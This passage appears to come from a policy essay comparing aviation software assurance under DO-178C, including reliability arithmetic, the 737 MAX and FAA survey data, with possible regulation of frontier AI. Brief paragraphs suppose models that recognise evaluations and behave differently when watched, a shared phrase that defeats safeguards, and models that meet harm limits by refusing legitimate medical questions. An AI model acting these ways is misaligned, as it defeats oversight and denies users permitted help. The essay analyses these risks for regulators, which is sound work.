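| Fewer than one failure in 1,000 emergencies | 3,000 | 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies |
| Fewer than one failure in a million AI conversations | 3 million | 50,000 hours of work, if a person checks each conversation for one minute |
| Fewer than one failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years on one aircraft |

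A single failure during the test raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the developer then changes the system to fix the fault, the earlier trials were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make software, so only another long run without failures would give confidence in the changed version. Retraining an AI model to correct a fault can also change its behaviour in areas unrelated to that fault.

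A developer could afford to run three million AI conversations, but judging them would be expensive. Another model could be the judge, but if it missed half the failures, the test would need six million conversations. If it always missed one kind of failure, no number of conversations would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini noticed a similar problem in 2011. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was increasingly whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that checked the answers.

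### Why aviation relies on process evidence

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined ways around this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

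One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, removing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Large bugs tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

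Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Programmers find the same cases difficult. To show that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would need to test as much as they would for a single highly reliable program.

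Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a much less demanding requirement or stop trying to confirm it by experiment. The aviation standard took the second option and set no numerical requirements for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote its explanation that the available methods of estimating those errors did not give enough confidence. DO-178C still offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate the most extreme reliability.

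The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) keeps the numerical guideline of 10⁻⁹ for the aircraft as a whole, but says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. For complex systems, it also describes "development assurance", a combination of controlled processes, checks and structured analysis used to build confidence that engineers have found and corrected their errors.

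Such low rates are impossible to measure, and Littlewood and Strigini say process evidence is also insufficient to establish them. If an assessor knows only that a company's method has succeeded on all of its first n projects, their formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will succeed. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. Rushby is more optimistic about aviation, and roughly estimates that Level A assurance may leave about a one in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to people using their argument to defend DO-178B as it stood.

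### Why test results may not predict an AI model's behaviour

The 3/p calculation assumes that the trials resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference. General-purpose AI models are used in even more varied ways. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

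Users also look for failures and share them. Suppose a phrase defeats a model's safeguards but occurs by chance in only one of every 100 million ordinary conversations. A test of three million conversations would miss it about 97% of the time. Once someone posted the phrase online, thousands of people could use it in a day, and the measured failure rate would no longer be a good estimate of how often the safeguards fail. Aircraft software does not have this problem with weather, because discovering a flaw in the software does not make the weather that triggers it more common.

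More trials are also of little use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Frontier developers have reported signs that some of their models recognise evaluations, though this does not prove that the models hide dangerous behaviour. But if a model could tell test conversations from real ones, even three million clean tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. A model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect an emissions test.

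Developers can make tests more realistic or sample real conversations after release. Sampling removes much of the difference between tests and use, but it finds failures only after they have reached users. It therefore suits frequent, minor harms much better than catastrophes that must never happen.

### Where a limit on failures could work

Advocates of measurement reply that most systems don't need aviation's failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance did not let a plant's safety analysis assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant had to have other protection. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 successful trials, which is feasible for a system that responds only to emergencies. Even Butler and Finelli accept that extreme reliability is measurable for a system that handles one input a day, if engineers can test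 each input in a tenth of a second. Testing to their own target would then take about 16 months.

The right limit may also depend on what the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot might reduce risk because human surgeons often make mistakes. They deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show. They think a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful because the public can then decide whether to accept the risk.

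Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, wrote in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A standard is therefore unlikely to require measurement, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

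Testing can also support process evidence instead of replacing it. Rushby multiplies the probability that software is imperfect by the probability that imperfect software fails, to get the probability that it fails overall. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically ask for random testing to show less than one failure in 1,000 demands. If they accepted process evidence that the chance of imperfection was below one in ten, testing would only need to show less than one failure in 100 demands to support the same claim. That would take about 300 trials instead of 3,000.

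This is of little help with a language model, which nobody expects to be perfect. It could help with a simple guard around the model, such as a program that blocks any payment above a fixed amount. Engineers might have good reason to believe that such a program is perfect, and could then test the model itself to a less demanding standard.

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that outcome-based rules can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Regulators can measure a factory chimney's emissions continuously with a sensor, but they cannot measure the risk of a nuclear meltdown directly and have to predict its probability from a model.

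Coglianese and colleagues summarise a 2002 workshop where some participants thought fixed designs might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own predictions too favourably. The organisers searched for systematic studies comparing outcome-based rules with other kinds and found none, so the general preference for outcome-based rules rested mostly on theory.

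A limit can also be measurable but too narrow. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes American rules for child-resistant medicine bottles. Companies met the standard with caps that adults also struggled to open, so some people left the bottles open, which increased the danger to children. An AI company could similarly meet a limit on harmful answers by making its model refuse many legitimate medical questions. The regulator would need a second limit, on unnecessary refusals.

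By these conditions, a regulator could reasonably limit how often an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy. The correct answer is known, errors are common enough to count, and an inspector can sample real conversations every month. A limit on how often a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon would meet almost none of these conditions. Testers cannot safely observe the outcome, one success may be too many, and the people most likely to attempt this will hide it.

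Coglianese himself favours another approach for AI, management-based regulation. Its rules require companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal but let them decide what the plan contains (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*). Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend this approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic. An inspector would examine a company's plans and records, and could use measured failure rates as part of the evidence where the company can obtain them.

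## What the aviation safety record shows about DO-178C

Inspecting a company's plans and records makes sense only if companies with good records tend to make safe products. Aviation offers the most encouraging example, because airliners have depended for decades on software developed under DO-178 and its revisions, and software errors have caused few disasters. But aviation also has thorough accident investigators, experienced manufacturers and trained pilots. If these account for most of its safety record, an AI standard modelled on DO-178C could copy the objectives but lack the conditions that made them effective.

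### The record since 2011

When Rushby reviewed the evidence in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, at least among airlines operating to North American and Western European standards. Warning systems that depend on software have also largely ended crashes in which disoriented pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground, which once accounted for half of all aviation deaths. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) called the record "comforting and surprising" for a world fleet of more than 22,000 certified jets.

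The term "software error" excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its computers delayed the braking systems that depend on sensing a firm landing. Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, counts this among several fatal accidents in which the requirements specified unsafe behaviour in circumstances nobody had foreseen. He makes a narrower claim than Rushby, that no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software implemented its requirements incorrectly.

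Software has been implicated in many lesser events. Daniels (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, mentions 15, most of them due to requirements, and suspects that others never became public. He also lists the loss of an Airbus A330 in 1994, which does not count against the record because the aircraft was on a test flight.

A more recent event came close to the kind of failure DO-178C is meant to prevent. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little altitude, but the same fault could have moved the elevators far enough to overstress the structure. Airbus traced the problem to new software that made a flight control computer vulnerable to cosmic radiation, which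 can flip a bit in its memory. EASA (2026) also attributes the vulnerability to a software update. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix.

In May 2026, before American investigators had finished their work, Daniels (2026) offered a guess in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* He suspects that the update added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as three copies of all critical data. The guidance published alongside DO-178C already recommends such protections. Their absence would be a programming error if the programmers had been told to include them, and another bad requirement if they had not.

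Minor faults in certified software are common enough to affect which versions airlines use. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that American airlines avoided the newest flight management software for years because of its glitches and kept a version almost a decade old. One glitch can make an automatic navigation function unavailable after a missed approach. According to *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA decided in October 2026 that this was not a safety concern because pilots keep full control and get clear warnings. The absence of crashes therefore doesn't mean that certified software is free of faults, since some of the protection comes from pilots who can take over and airlines that can refuse an update.

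### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had added MCAS to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, caused by the placement of its engines.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too high, the software moved the tail's stabiliser to bring the nose down. With a working sensor, the measured angle then fell and MCAS stopped. But a sensor stuck at a high reading gave the same reading however far the nose dropped, so MCAS could activate repeatedly until the stabiliser reached its limit. Daniels sees no evidence that the software failed to meet its requirements.

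Daniels thinks Boeing made two main mistakes. First, it graded MCAS as Level C because each activation could move the stabiliser only slightly, at first by 0.6 degrees and later by 2.5. Boeing overlooked that repeated activations could move it past that limit, and the low grade reduced the FAA's oversight. Second, as Daniels understands it, Boeing tested the requirement by applying 2.5 degrees of movement in a simulator and confirming that a pilot could counteract it. It doesn't appear to have simulated a failed sensor.

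Most of the mistakes with MCAS were made before DO-178C applied. A Level A project would have had to meet more objectives, with more independent checking, but the checkers would still have compared the code with the same flawed requirement. The correct classification would have mattered more for the aircraft's design. As Rushby notes, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic condition, so Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

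Engineers disagree about whether software testing could have found the problem. One participant in the discussion that Daniels joined suggested that repeated activations or stress tests might have revealed it. Another replied that the danger came from the interaction of the sensor, the pilot and MCAS, which testing the software in isolation was unlikely to expose. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) supports the second view and suggests that DO-178C's focus on testing may distract from the management of requirements. A repeated test would have shown the stabiliser moving further each time, but the requirement gave the tester no basis for calling this wrong.

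The link between software levels and pilots' ability to recover from failures was also weak. *Correctness by Construction* notes that one of its contributors knew of no rule requiring manufacturers to reconsider a software level when pilots find recovery difficult. An engineer might assign software Level C on the assumption that pilots can correct its mistakes, and not have to change the level after simulator sessions show that pilots struggle to do so.

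The causes of software failures are better evidence for DO-178C than the number of crashes. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The standard concentrates on whether code matches its requirements, and few dangerous mismatches get through. This is what one would expect if the standard's objectives worked, though careful programmers might have achieved the same without it. The failures also show that the objectives don't reliably catch bad requirements. Similarly, an AI standard that only checked a model against its developer's written description of good behaviour would miss any danger the description had overlooked.

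### Rushby's estimate for Level A

Rushby tried to work out how much assurance the standard provides on its own. He uses the same formula as for nuclear software, in which only imperfect software can fail:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect)

Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the last term to 1. If the absence of crashes proved a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of imperfection at Level A would have to be about equally small. Rushby doubts this, because several incidents involved software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He substitutes other figures, none of which anyone has measured:

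| Quantity | Rushby's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of recent flight software | About 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse | A rough judgement from one accident and several incidents |
| Chance that imperfect software fails | Below 10⁻³ | An assumption about what testing of the whole aircraft achieves |
| Chance that Level A software is imperfect | About 10⁻⁴ | The first figure divided by the second |

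The accident in the first row is the 2008 upset of a Qantas A330, which seriously injured people. *Single event upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that studies solar activity, relates the accident to software problems and hardware limitations. The figure in the second row includes credit for system and flight testing, though developers do not claim that credit under DO-178B. Rushby calls the figure "plausible" and the result only "possible". He also admits to taking shortcuts, such as applying a formula for failures per demand to rates per hour.

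The result is sensitive to the second figure. If imperfect software failed ten times less often, the same overall failure rate would imply ten times as many imperfect programs, or 1 in 1,000. The lower rate of failure seems more realistic for software already in service. In a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours would show up about once a day, and engineers would soon fix it. Faults that stay hidden for years must appear much less often, so Rushby's estimate may understate the share of Level A programs that are imperfect.

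Some engineers reject such calculations altogether. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a counter that works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next attempt. A probability based on its past successes would be badly wrong. Rushby's calculation is still useful for showing that a good safety record does not prove that the development process alone achieved a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

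There is also little evidence that the levels differ in practice. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. But the analysis counted suspicious features in the code rather than dangerous failures. The two levels also have almost the same objectives, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

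### What else keeps aircraft safe

Rushby found some of the flaws in incident reports so glaring that he wondered how the software had passed DO-178B. One explanation he considers is that conditions outside the standard contribute a lot to the good safety record. Thomas (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, adds that manufacturers' survival depends on avoiding crashes, and that they invest heavily in designs that tolerate the failure of a component. The table compares these conditions with those in frontier AI.

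| Condition | Aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Investigators examine accidents and incidents and publish the causes | Europe and California require reports of serious incidents, but have no comparable public investigator |
| Few, experienced companies | A small number of firms, most with long histories and a safety culture | A small number of firms, with much shorter histories |
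| Slow change | Generations of similar aircraft 10 or 20 years apart | New models every few months |
| Close integrators | Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers | Many businesses build products on a model without its developer's close involvement |
| Delegated reviewers | Experts inside the companies check work for the FAA | No established equivalent |
| Commercial incentives | A crash can threaten the manufacturer's survival | Harm can be hard to trace to one model |
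| Tolerance of failures | Backup systems and pilots who can take over | Filters and human review in some products, little supervision in others |

Frontier AI clearly shares only one of aviation's conditions, the small number of companies. Governments could supply some of the others by law. For example, they could create an independent investigator fairly quickly, and its reports would be useful under whichever kind of standard they chose. Slow change is much harder to supply, because governments would have to delay new models.

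The last row may matter more than the aviation record suggests. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails. When an AI agent works for hours without supervision, no human is there to take over if it fails.

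These conditions do not guarantee safety even where they exist. Boeing was experienced and worked closely with its suppliers, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) blames the 737 MAX accidents partly on a breakdown in Boeing's safety culture and on the FAA's delegation of much of the certification to Boeing itself. Rushby had already warned that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies with no safety tradition and supervising them less closely. If conditions outside the standard produced much of the safety record, their decline could make aircraft less safe even if every project still met every objective.

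### The argument behind the objectives

One way to separate DO-178C's contribution to safety from the industry's is to ask why meeting its objectives should make software safe. The standard does not state the reasons. In September 2012, NASA and the FAA agreed to a project called Explicate '78 to write down the missing argument as an assurance case. NASA's researchers began with Level D and added whatever each higher level required. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents the result.

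*Making the Implicit Explicit*, an interim account by Holloway, identifies an assumption that DO-178C does not state: that confidence in the software's correctness is enough for confidence that it will not contribute to unsafe conditions. The assumption holds only if other engineers have analysed the system's hazards adequately, given the software the right safety requirements, and checked any new requirements that arise during development. The 737 MAX had an inadequate hazard analysis and the wrong safety requirements for its software.

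Holloway also made a preliminary sorting of the 71 Level A objectives by their role in the argument:

| Role | Objectives at Level A | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support for correctness | 21 | The finished code complies with the high-level requirements |
| Confidence in that support | 36 | The tests run every statement in the code |
| Context | 14 | The project defines its activities |

Software can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements, but people have less reason to believe that it is. About half of the Level A objectives serve to support that belief. A company that dropped one might see no harm for years, so it is hard to tell a useless objective from an important one. Daniels fears that an industry trying to cut costs "could stop doing something that really matters".

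Nine months before the first 737 MAX crash, Holloway and Graydon published their observation that DO-178C relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. They also found it difficult to discern the warrants, the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Even so, they thought an alternative based on assurance cases seemed feasible. Writing out the argument reveals the assumptions behind the standard, but it cannot show whether meeting the objectives makes aircraft safer.

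### Testing whether a standard works

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, describes ideas from a 2014 workshop on how to test whether software safety standards work. The researchers are not convinced that aviation's safety record shows DO-178C works, because careful developers might explain both good compliance and safe aircraft. Nobody has accurately measured how closely compliance and safety are correlated, and a standard that suited past systems may not suit more complex or autonomous ones.

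People also disagree about what it means for a standard to "work". It might limit the uncertainty in a claim about safety, prevent particular mistakes, or teach developers good practice and keep incompetent ones out. It might also work mainly by giving officials the power to refuse approval until a company improves its design. If so, the wording of the objectives matters less than the skill and authority of the people who apply them. Some participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard.

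Graydon and Holloway discuss four strategies for research, each with a serious weakness:

| Strategy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare the dangerous defects found after release in software built to different standards | Other differences between industries could explain the result |
| Assess each part | Run experiments on whether MC/DC testing finds more errors | A technique may work only in combination with others |
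| Test necessary conditions | Find out whether assessors interpret an objective in the same way | This can reveal a problem but cannot show that the standard works |
| Look at past problems | Check whether a known type of fault becomes rarer after a new requirement | New types of fault may appear |

Data for such studies are scarce. Companies keep their defect records private for fear of helping competitors or inviting lawsuits, and professional engineers rarely have time to volunteer for long experiments. Graydon and Holloway suggest that standards committees define what success would mean, that a trusted broker collect and anonymise companies' data, and that employers let staff take part in studies.

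Daniels proposes an experiment that would not need company records. One team would take existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and verify it to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and finally for Level A. Researchers would count the defects found at each level and compare them with the effort. This could show whether the higher levels find more programming errors, but not whether the standard leads people to write better software. It would also reveal little about bad requirements, the main source of problems in flight.

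AI regulators could start collecting such data before their standards are settled. They could record which tests and safeguards each developer used for a model, then compare these records with the failures people find after release. Minor failures of AI models, unlike airliner crashes, are common enough for this comparison. But with so few frontier developers, the records would be hard to keep anonymous, since anyone who knew the industry could probably guess which company they came from.

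## How consistently people interpret objectives

Comparing defect records with the objectives each developer met would be of little use if developers disagreed about what meeting an objective involves. They can easily disagree under an objective-based standard, because each company decides for itself what an objective requires and then has to persuade an inspector. The most detailed evidence on how this works in aviation comes from a survey of people who used DO-178B, the version before DO-178C. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the results.

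### The 1999 survey

The FAA commissioned the work after companies complained that software approval took too much time and money. The team had five members, including Nancy Leveson and John Knight, and excluded FAA staff and manufacturers to limit bias. At a workshop in 1998, participants raised more than 200 concerns, which the team condensed into 14 issues. Participants in a second workshop ranked inconsistency between the FAA's certification offices as the most important issue.

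The team then asked companies with DO-178B experience to register suitable staff for a survey. 416 people from more than 70 companies registered, and 300 returned the questionnaire between December 1998 and February 1999. Of the replies, 292 were usable. About two-thirds of respondents had worked in aviation software for at least ten years, but 71% had completed five or fewer DO-178B projects. A research centre at the University of Virginia removed names from the replies so that people could criticise their regulator safely.

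The sample was not random, because nobody had a list of everyone who used DO-178B. Companies chose whom to register, and only American companies took part. The team did not survey the FAA's own engineers, so the results mostly reflect the applicants' views.

### What users made of the objectives

The team asked whether written policy was adequate for eight parts of the work, from planning and requirements to verification and quality assurance. For every part, at least 85% of respondents rated the policy barely sufficient or insufficient. "Barely sufficient" was the most common answer, so the 85% includes many people who thought the policy was just adequate. For special topics, such as reusing old software or proposing an alternative to DO-178B, the most common answer was "insufficient".

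Of the respondents, 52.3% disagreed that enough information was available for interpreting DO-178B. On seven other topics, such as preparing for an audit or setting a software level, most were neutral or thought there was enough information.

How well people understood the standard depended on the topic. About 86% knew that verification "with independence", a term DO-178B defines, requires a different person but not a different organisation. People did much worse with derived requirements, which are features of the software design that do not trace directly to a high-level requirement.

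The programmers of a cargo-hold fire computer might decide that it should restart after a memory fault. Nobody asked for this feature, and a restart during a fire could delay the warning. DO-178B calls such an addition a derived requirement, and the team must identify it and submit it to a safety assessment. Only 9% of respondents said they did exactly this. Another 40% looked for an existing, loosely related requirement to link the feature to, and 21% created a placeholder requirement. Both methods can make the records look complete even if no safety engineer has considered the feature. This matters because 22.6% of respondents said that derived requirements had led to a safety-related change in a system's design.

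Practice also varied for MC/DC, the test-coverage measure for Level A software. Thirteen people with Level A experience said they performed it on neither source code nor object code, although Hayhurst and colleagues thought the number should have been zero. Some of the thirteen may have left the testing to colleagues. More worryingly, 32.5% said they did structural coverage independently of their requirements-based tests, so they could have reached the required coverage without learning how thorough those tests were.

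Such differences might help explain why people disagreed about whether MC/DC is useful. About 71% said it never or rarely found errors, but 21 people said it had helped them find safety-critical ones. Hayhurst and colleagues suggested investigating whether the people who found errors performed MC/DC differently from those who did not.

### Disagreement among FAA offices

Of the 77 respondents who worked on airborne software and knew their main certification office well enough to rate it, 52 had dealt with more than one office. In the previous three years, 39 of those 52 had received inconsistent guidance, interpretations or procedural requirements from different offices. About half of the 39 called the differences fundamental, and 61% said they had led to major extra costs.

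Inconsistency within a single office was less common, but 26 of the 77 had experienced it. It most often concerned how to interpret DO-178B. Half of those who rated their office said it had gone back on a spoken agreement, and 20% said it had gone back on a written one. Their most common explanation was that FAA staff had changed, which suggests that approval could depend on which engineer handled the project.

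These are the recollections of a few dozen people, and some of the differences may have been justified because the products differed. The FAA's audits provide broader evidence. Of the respondents who gave an opinion on audit depth, 42.8% said it was about right and the same share said it varied significantly.

Some workshop participants alleged that companies moved between offices to find favourable treatment. The survey did not support this, since respondents said they used several offices mainly because of where their customers were. But according to AIN's *FAA act ambiguous certification regs next month* (2013), "shopping around" for a welcome answer has been common "for as long as anyone can remember". The extent of the practice is unclear, because companies may not admit in a survey that they look for a lenient office, and the trade press may repeat rumours.

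One respondent feared that inconsistency made aircraft less safe, because the least safe equipment would face the least regulatory work and become the most competitive. The survey could not test this, but 28% of respondents had worked on a DO-178B-compliant system whose software-related error led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, which are notices that tell operators about a problem or its remedy. These respondents named 146 causes, of which 69 concerned requirements, 32 design and 35 coding.

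Those 35 coding errors seem to conflict with Rushby's report that essentially no flight software failures come from programming errors, but the two findings are not directly comparable. The survey included errors that manufacturers fixed before they caused an accident, and several respondents may have reported the same error.

### Why DO-178B needs interpreting

Hayhurst and colleagues give three reasons why people have to interpret DO-178B:

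- It states what is required and not how to develop software.
- Its terminology is ambiguous.
- It requires unusual practices, such as MC/DC and tool qualification (checking the software tools that engineers rely on), without enough background information.

Only the freedom to choose a method is inherent in an objective-based standard. A checklist can also contain ambiguous terms and unexplained practices, and better drafting could reduce both problems in either kind of standard. The high score on independence suggests that a clear definition helps. The survey is therefore evidence partly against how the committee wrote DO-178B and partly against objectives.

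Letting companies choose their own methods makes inspectors' work harder. Companies propose different methods, many of which do not appear in textbooks, and some may not meet the objectives. Hayhurst and colleagues conclude that inspectors need a good background in software engineering to judge which methods meet them, and that the FAA had too few people with that background.

Hayhurst and colleagues reject the idea that applicants' inexperience explains much of the trouble. Of the respondents with six or more DO-178B approvals, 31% were dissatisfied with the FAA's approval process, compared with 26% of those with one to five.

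The figures for the written guidance are less clear. Of people with only some software engineering experience, 47% were dissatisfied with it, compared with 25% of those with extensive experience. Experience probably helps engineers work with guidance that lacks detail, but it cannot protect them from inspectors who disagree.

Although far more than 30% of respondents criticised the guidance on particular topics, 70.4% were satisfied with the approval process as a whole or neutral about it. Perhaps this is because they could ask someone who knew what the FAA would accept, rather than relying on the text alone.

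### Designated engineering representatives

That person was often a designated engineering representative. These experts gave most of the data approvals for airborne products in the United States at the time of the survey. More than 80% of the 177 respondents who had worked with one on software were satisfied.

The representatives also seemed to predict the FAA's decisions fairly well. Only 19 of the 177 respondents said a certification office had overruled or disputed their representative in the previous three years. Slightly under 15% said an office had asked for data the representative had not identified. On ground-based systems, where representatives could advise but not approve, 28 of 30 respondents said the representatives had made DO-178B easier to understand and comply with.

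Of 58 people who had worked on projects with several software representatives, 41% said that disagreements between the representatives had caused delays and wasted resources. About 15% of respondents had done major rework because a new representative disagreed with the previous one, so one expert's interpretation might not hold after that expert left.

The FAA appointed representatives who already met its criteria and did not train them in the usual sense. About 44% of respondents thought the FAA's training of representatives was inadequate, and only about 28% worked for companies that offered training specific to the role. Respondents who considered a representative's background inadequate most often mentioned a lack of software engineering knowledge.

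### Documents that explain the standard

Regulators and standards committees also published explanations. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, first met in 1990 to coordinate positions on the drafting of DO-178B. It later found that many projects did not comply with the finished standard and that authorities assessed projects very differently. In response, CAST proposed reviews at four set stages. The FAA adopted these reviews and wrote a job aid with questions for reviewers to ask at each stage.

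| Document | First issued | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST position papers | 1998 | Regulators' views on disputed points | Neither policy nor official guidance |
| DO-248 | 1999 | Answers to common questions, and discussion papers | Clarifies the standard without adding to it |
| FAA Advisory Circular 00-69 | 2017 | Best practices for software development | Information, not official guidance |

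Many of these documents deal with the same problems as the survey. CAST issued papers on independence, alternatives to DO-178B and tracing source code to object code. Another CAST paper, from 2002, covered what counts as a "decision" for MC/DC. A point where the program branches clearly counts, but a program can also work out whether "A and B" is true and store the answer. If that counts too, engineers may need many more tests. The survey team had also recommended a tutorial on MC/DC, and Hayhurst co-wrote the one NASA published in 2001.

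The first CAST papers and DO-248 appeared six or seven years after DO-178B. Aviation's methods change slowly enough to allow such a delay, but an AI standard would need explanations of its objectives almost from the start.

Some of this material has become harder to find. CAST has not met since October 2016, and the FAA has removed CAST's position papers from its website and replaced them with documents that omit some of their content. Circular 00-69 also has less guidance on assessing the impact of software changes than the FAA order that previously covered the subject. DO-178C and its supplements settled some of the old questions, but a newcomer may still need advice from someone who remembers the earlier papers.

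### Training and consulting

Trainers, consultants and tool vendors sell much of this advice. *Your guide to implementing DO-178C standard*, from the engineering software company Ansys, describes compliance as "a huge lift" because companies have to define and document their own methods. AFuzion's *DO-178C Intro, Compliance* is a free 15-page introduction to the standard for engineers and managers. Both companies benefit if customers believe compliance is difficult, so their descriptions are weak evidence of how difficult it is.

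Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of what companies spend on this help. In a questionnaire, ten European avionics organisations estimated that verification and certification took 40% of a project's budget on average. But that figure includes all reviews and testing, much of which a careful company would do under any standard.

The evidence about what newcomers learn is better. Marques and Yelisetty's *Challenges in Teaching Aeronautical Software Quality Standards RTCA DO-178C and RTCA DO-200B* describes a 40-hour university course in Brazil that also covers a standard for aeronautical data. Between 2018 and 2023, 245 students took the course, mainly new graduates from various branches of engineering. They learned about planning, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance through lectures, exercises and case studies.

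Marques and Yelisetty found that students need examples of how to meet the requirements, in addition to being taught the text of the standard. These examples are hard to find in the literature and may depend on the instructor's professional experience. The share of students who thought the course balanced theory and practice rose from 55% in 2018 to 96.6% in 2023. This shows that students liked the practical work, but it doesn't measure whether they could apply the standard correctly afterwards. Instructors from different companies could also teach different ways of meeting the same objective.

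### Whether a common baseline emerged

Years of shared practice could in principle produce a baseline set of activities that a profession accepts as the normal way to meet an objective. The 1999 survey tests this indirectly, through a question about how much of each activity companies would do if DO-178B did not require it.

| Activity | Share who would do the same or almost as much |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Almost 73% |
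| Tracing requirements through development and testing | Almost 66% |
| Independent verification | 58.5% |
| Tool qualification | Less than 37% |
| MC/DC | About 24% |

By this measure, quality assurance, traceability and independent checking were already normal practice for most companies. Many did MC/DC and tool qualification mainly because they had to. A voluntary baseline would probably have included much less of both, even though 44% of those who had experience with tool qualification said it had revealed errors in a development tool.

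DO-178B's text also seems to have encouraged common habits. About 73% of respondents followed its document outlines strictly or closely, although company procedures usually determined the format. There is no comparable evidence on whether training and consulting made companies' methods more alike. Consultants with many clients could spread a common approach, but each could also spread a different one.

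Companies can do the same activity and still disagree about what it has to achieve. Of the respondents, 99% used traceability to check that they had covered the requirements, but few handled derived requirements as DO-178B specifies.

### Complaints since 1999

Complaints about inconsistency continued after regulators published their explanations. For *Aviation Safety* (2010), a report on aviation approvals in general, the US Congress's audit office, GAO, interviewed 13 industry officials. Ten said that they or their members had seen the FAA reach different decisions on similar submissions. Industry representatives attributed the variation partly to performance-based regulations, which allow several ways to comply, and partly to FAA staff's professional judgement.

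The auditors found no evidence that quantified the problem across the industry. The people they consulted generally thought the approval processes contributed to safety and worked well most of the time. Most respondents in 1999 had likewise been satisfied or neutral. GAO testified in 2014 that studies since 1980 had raised questions about varying interpretations. The software standard, DO-178, first came out in 1982, so it cannot be the only cause.

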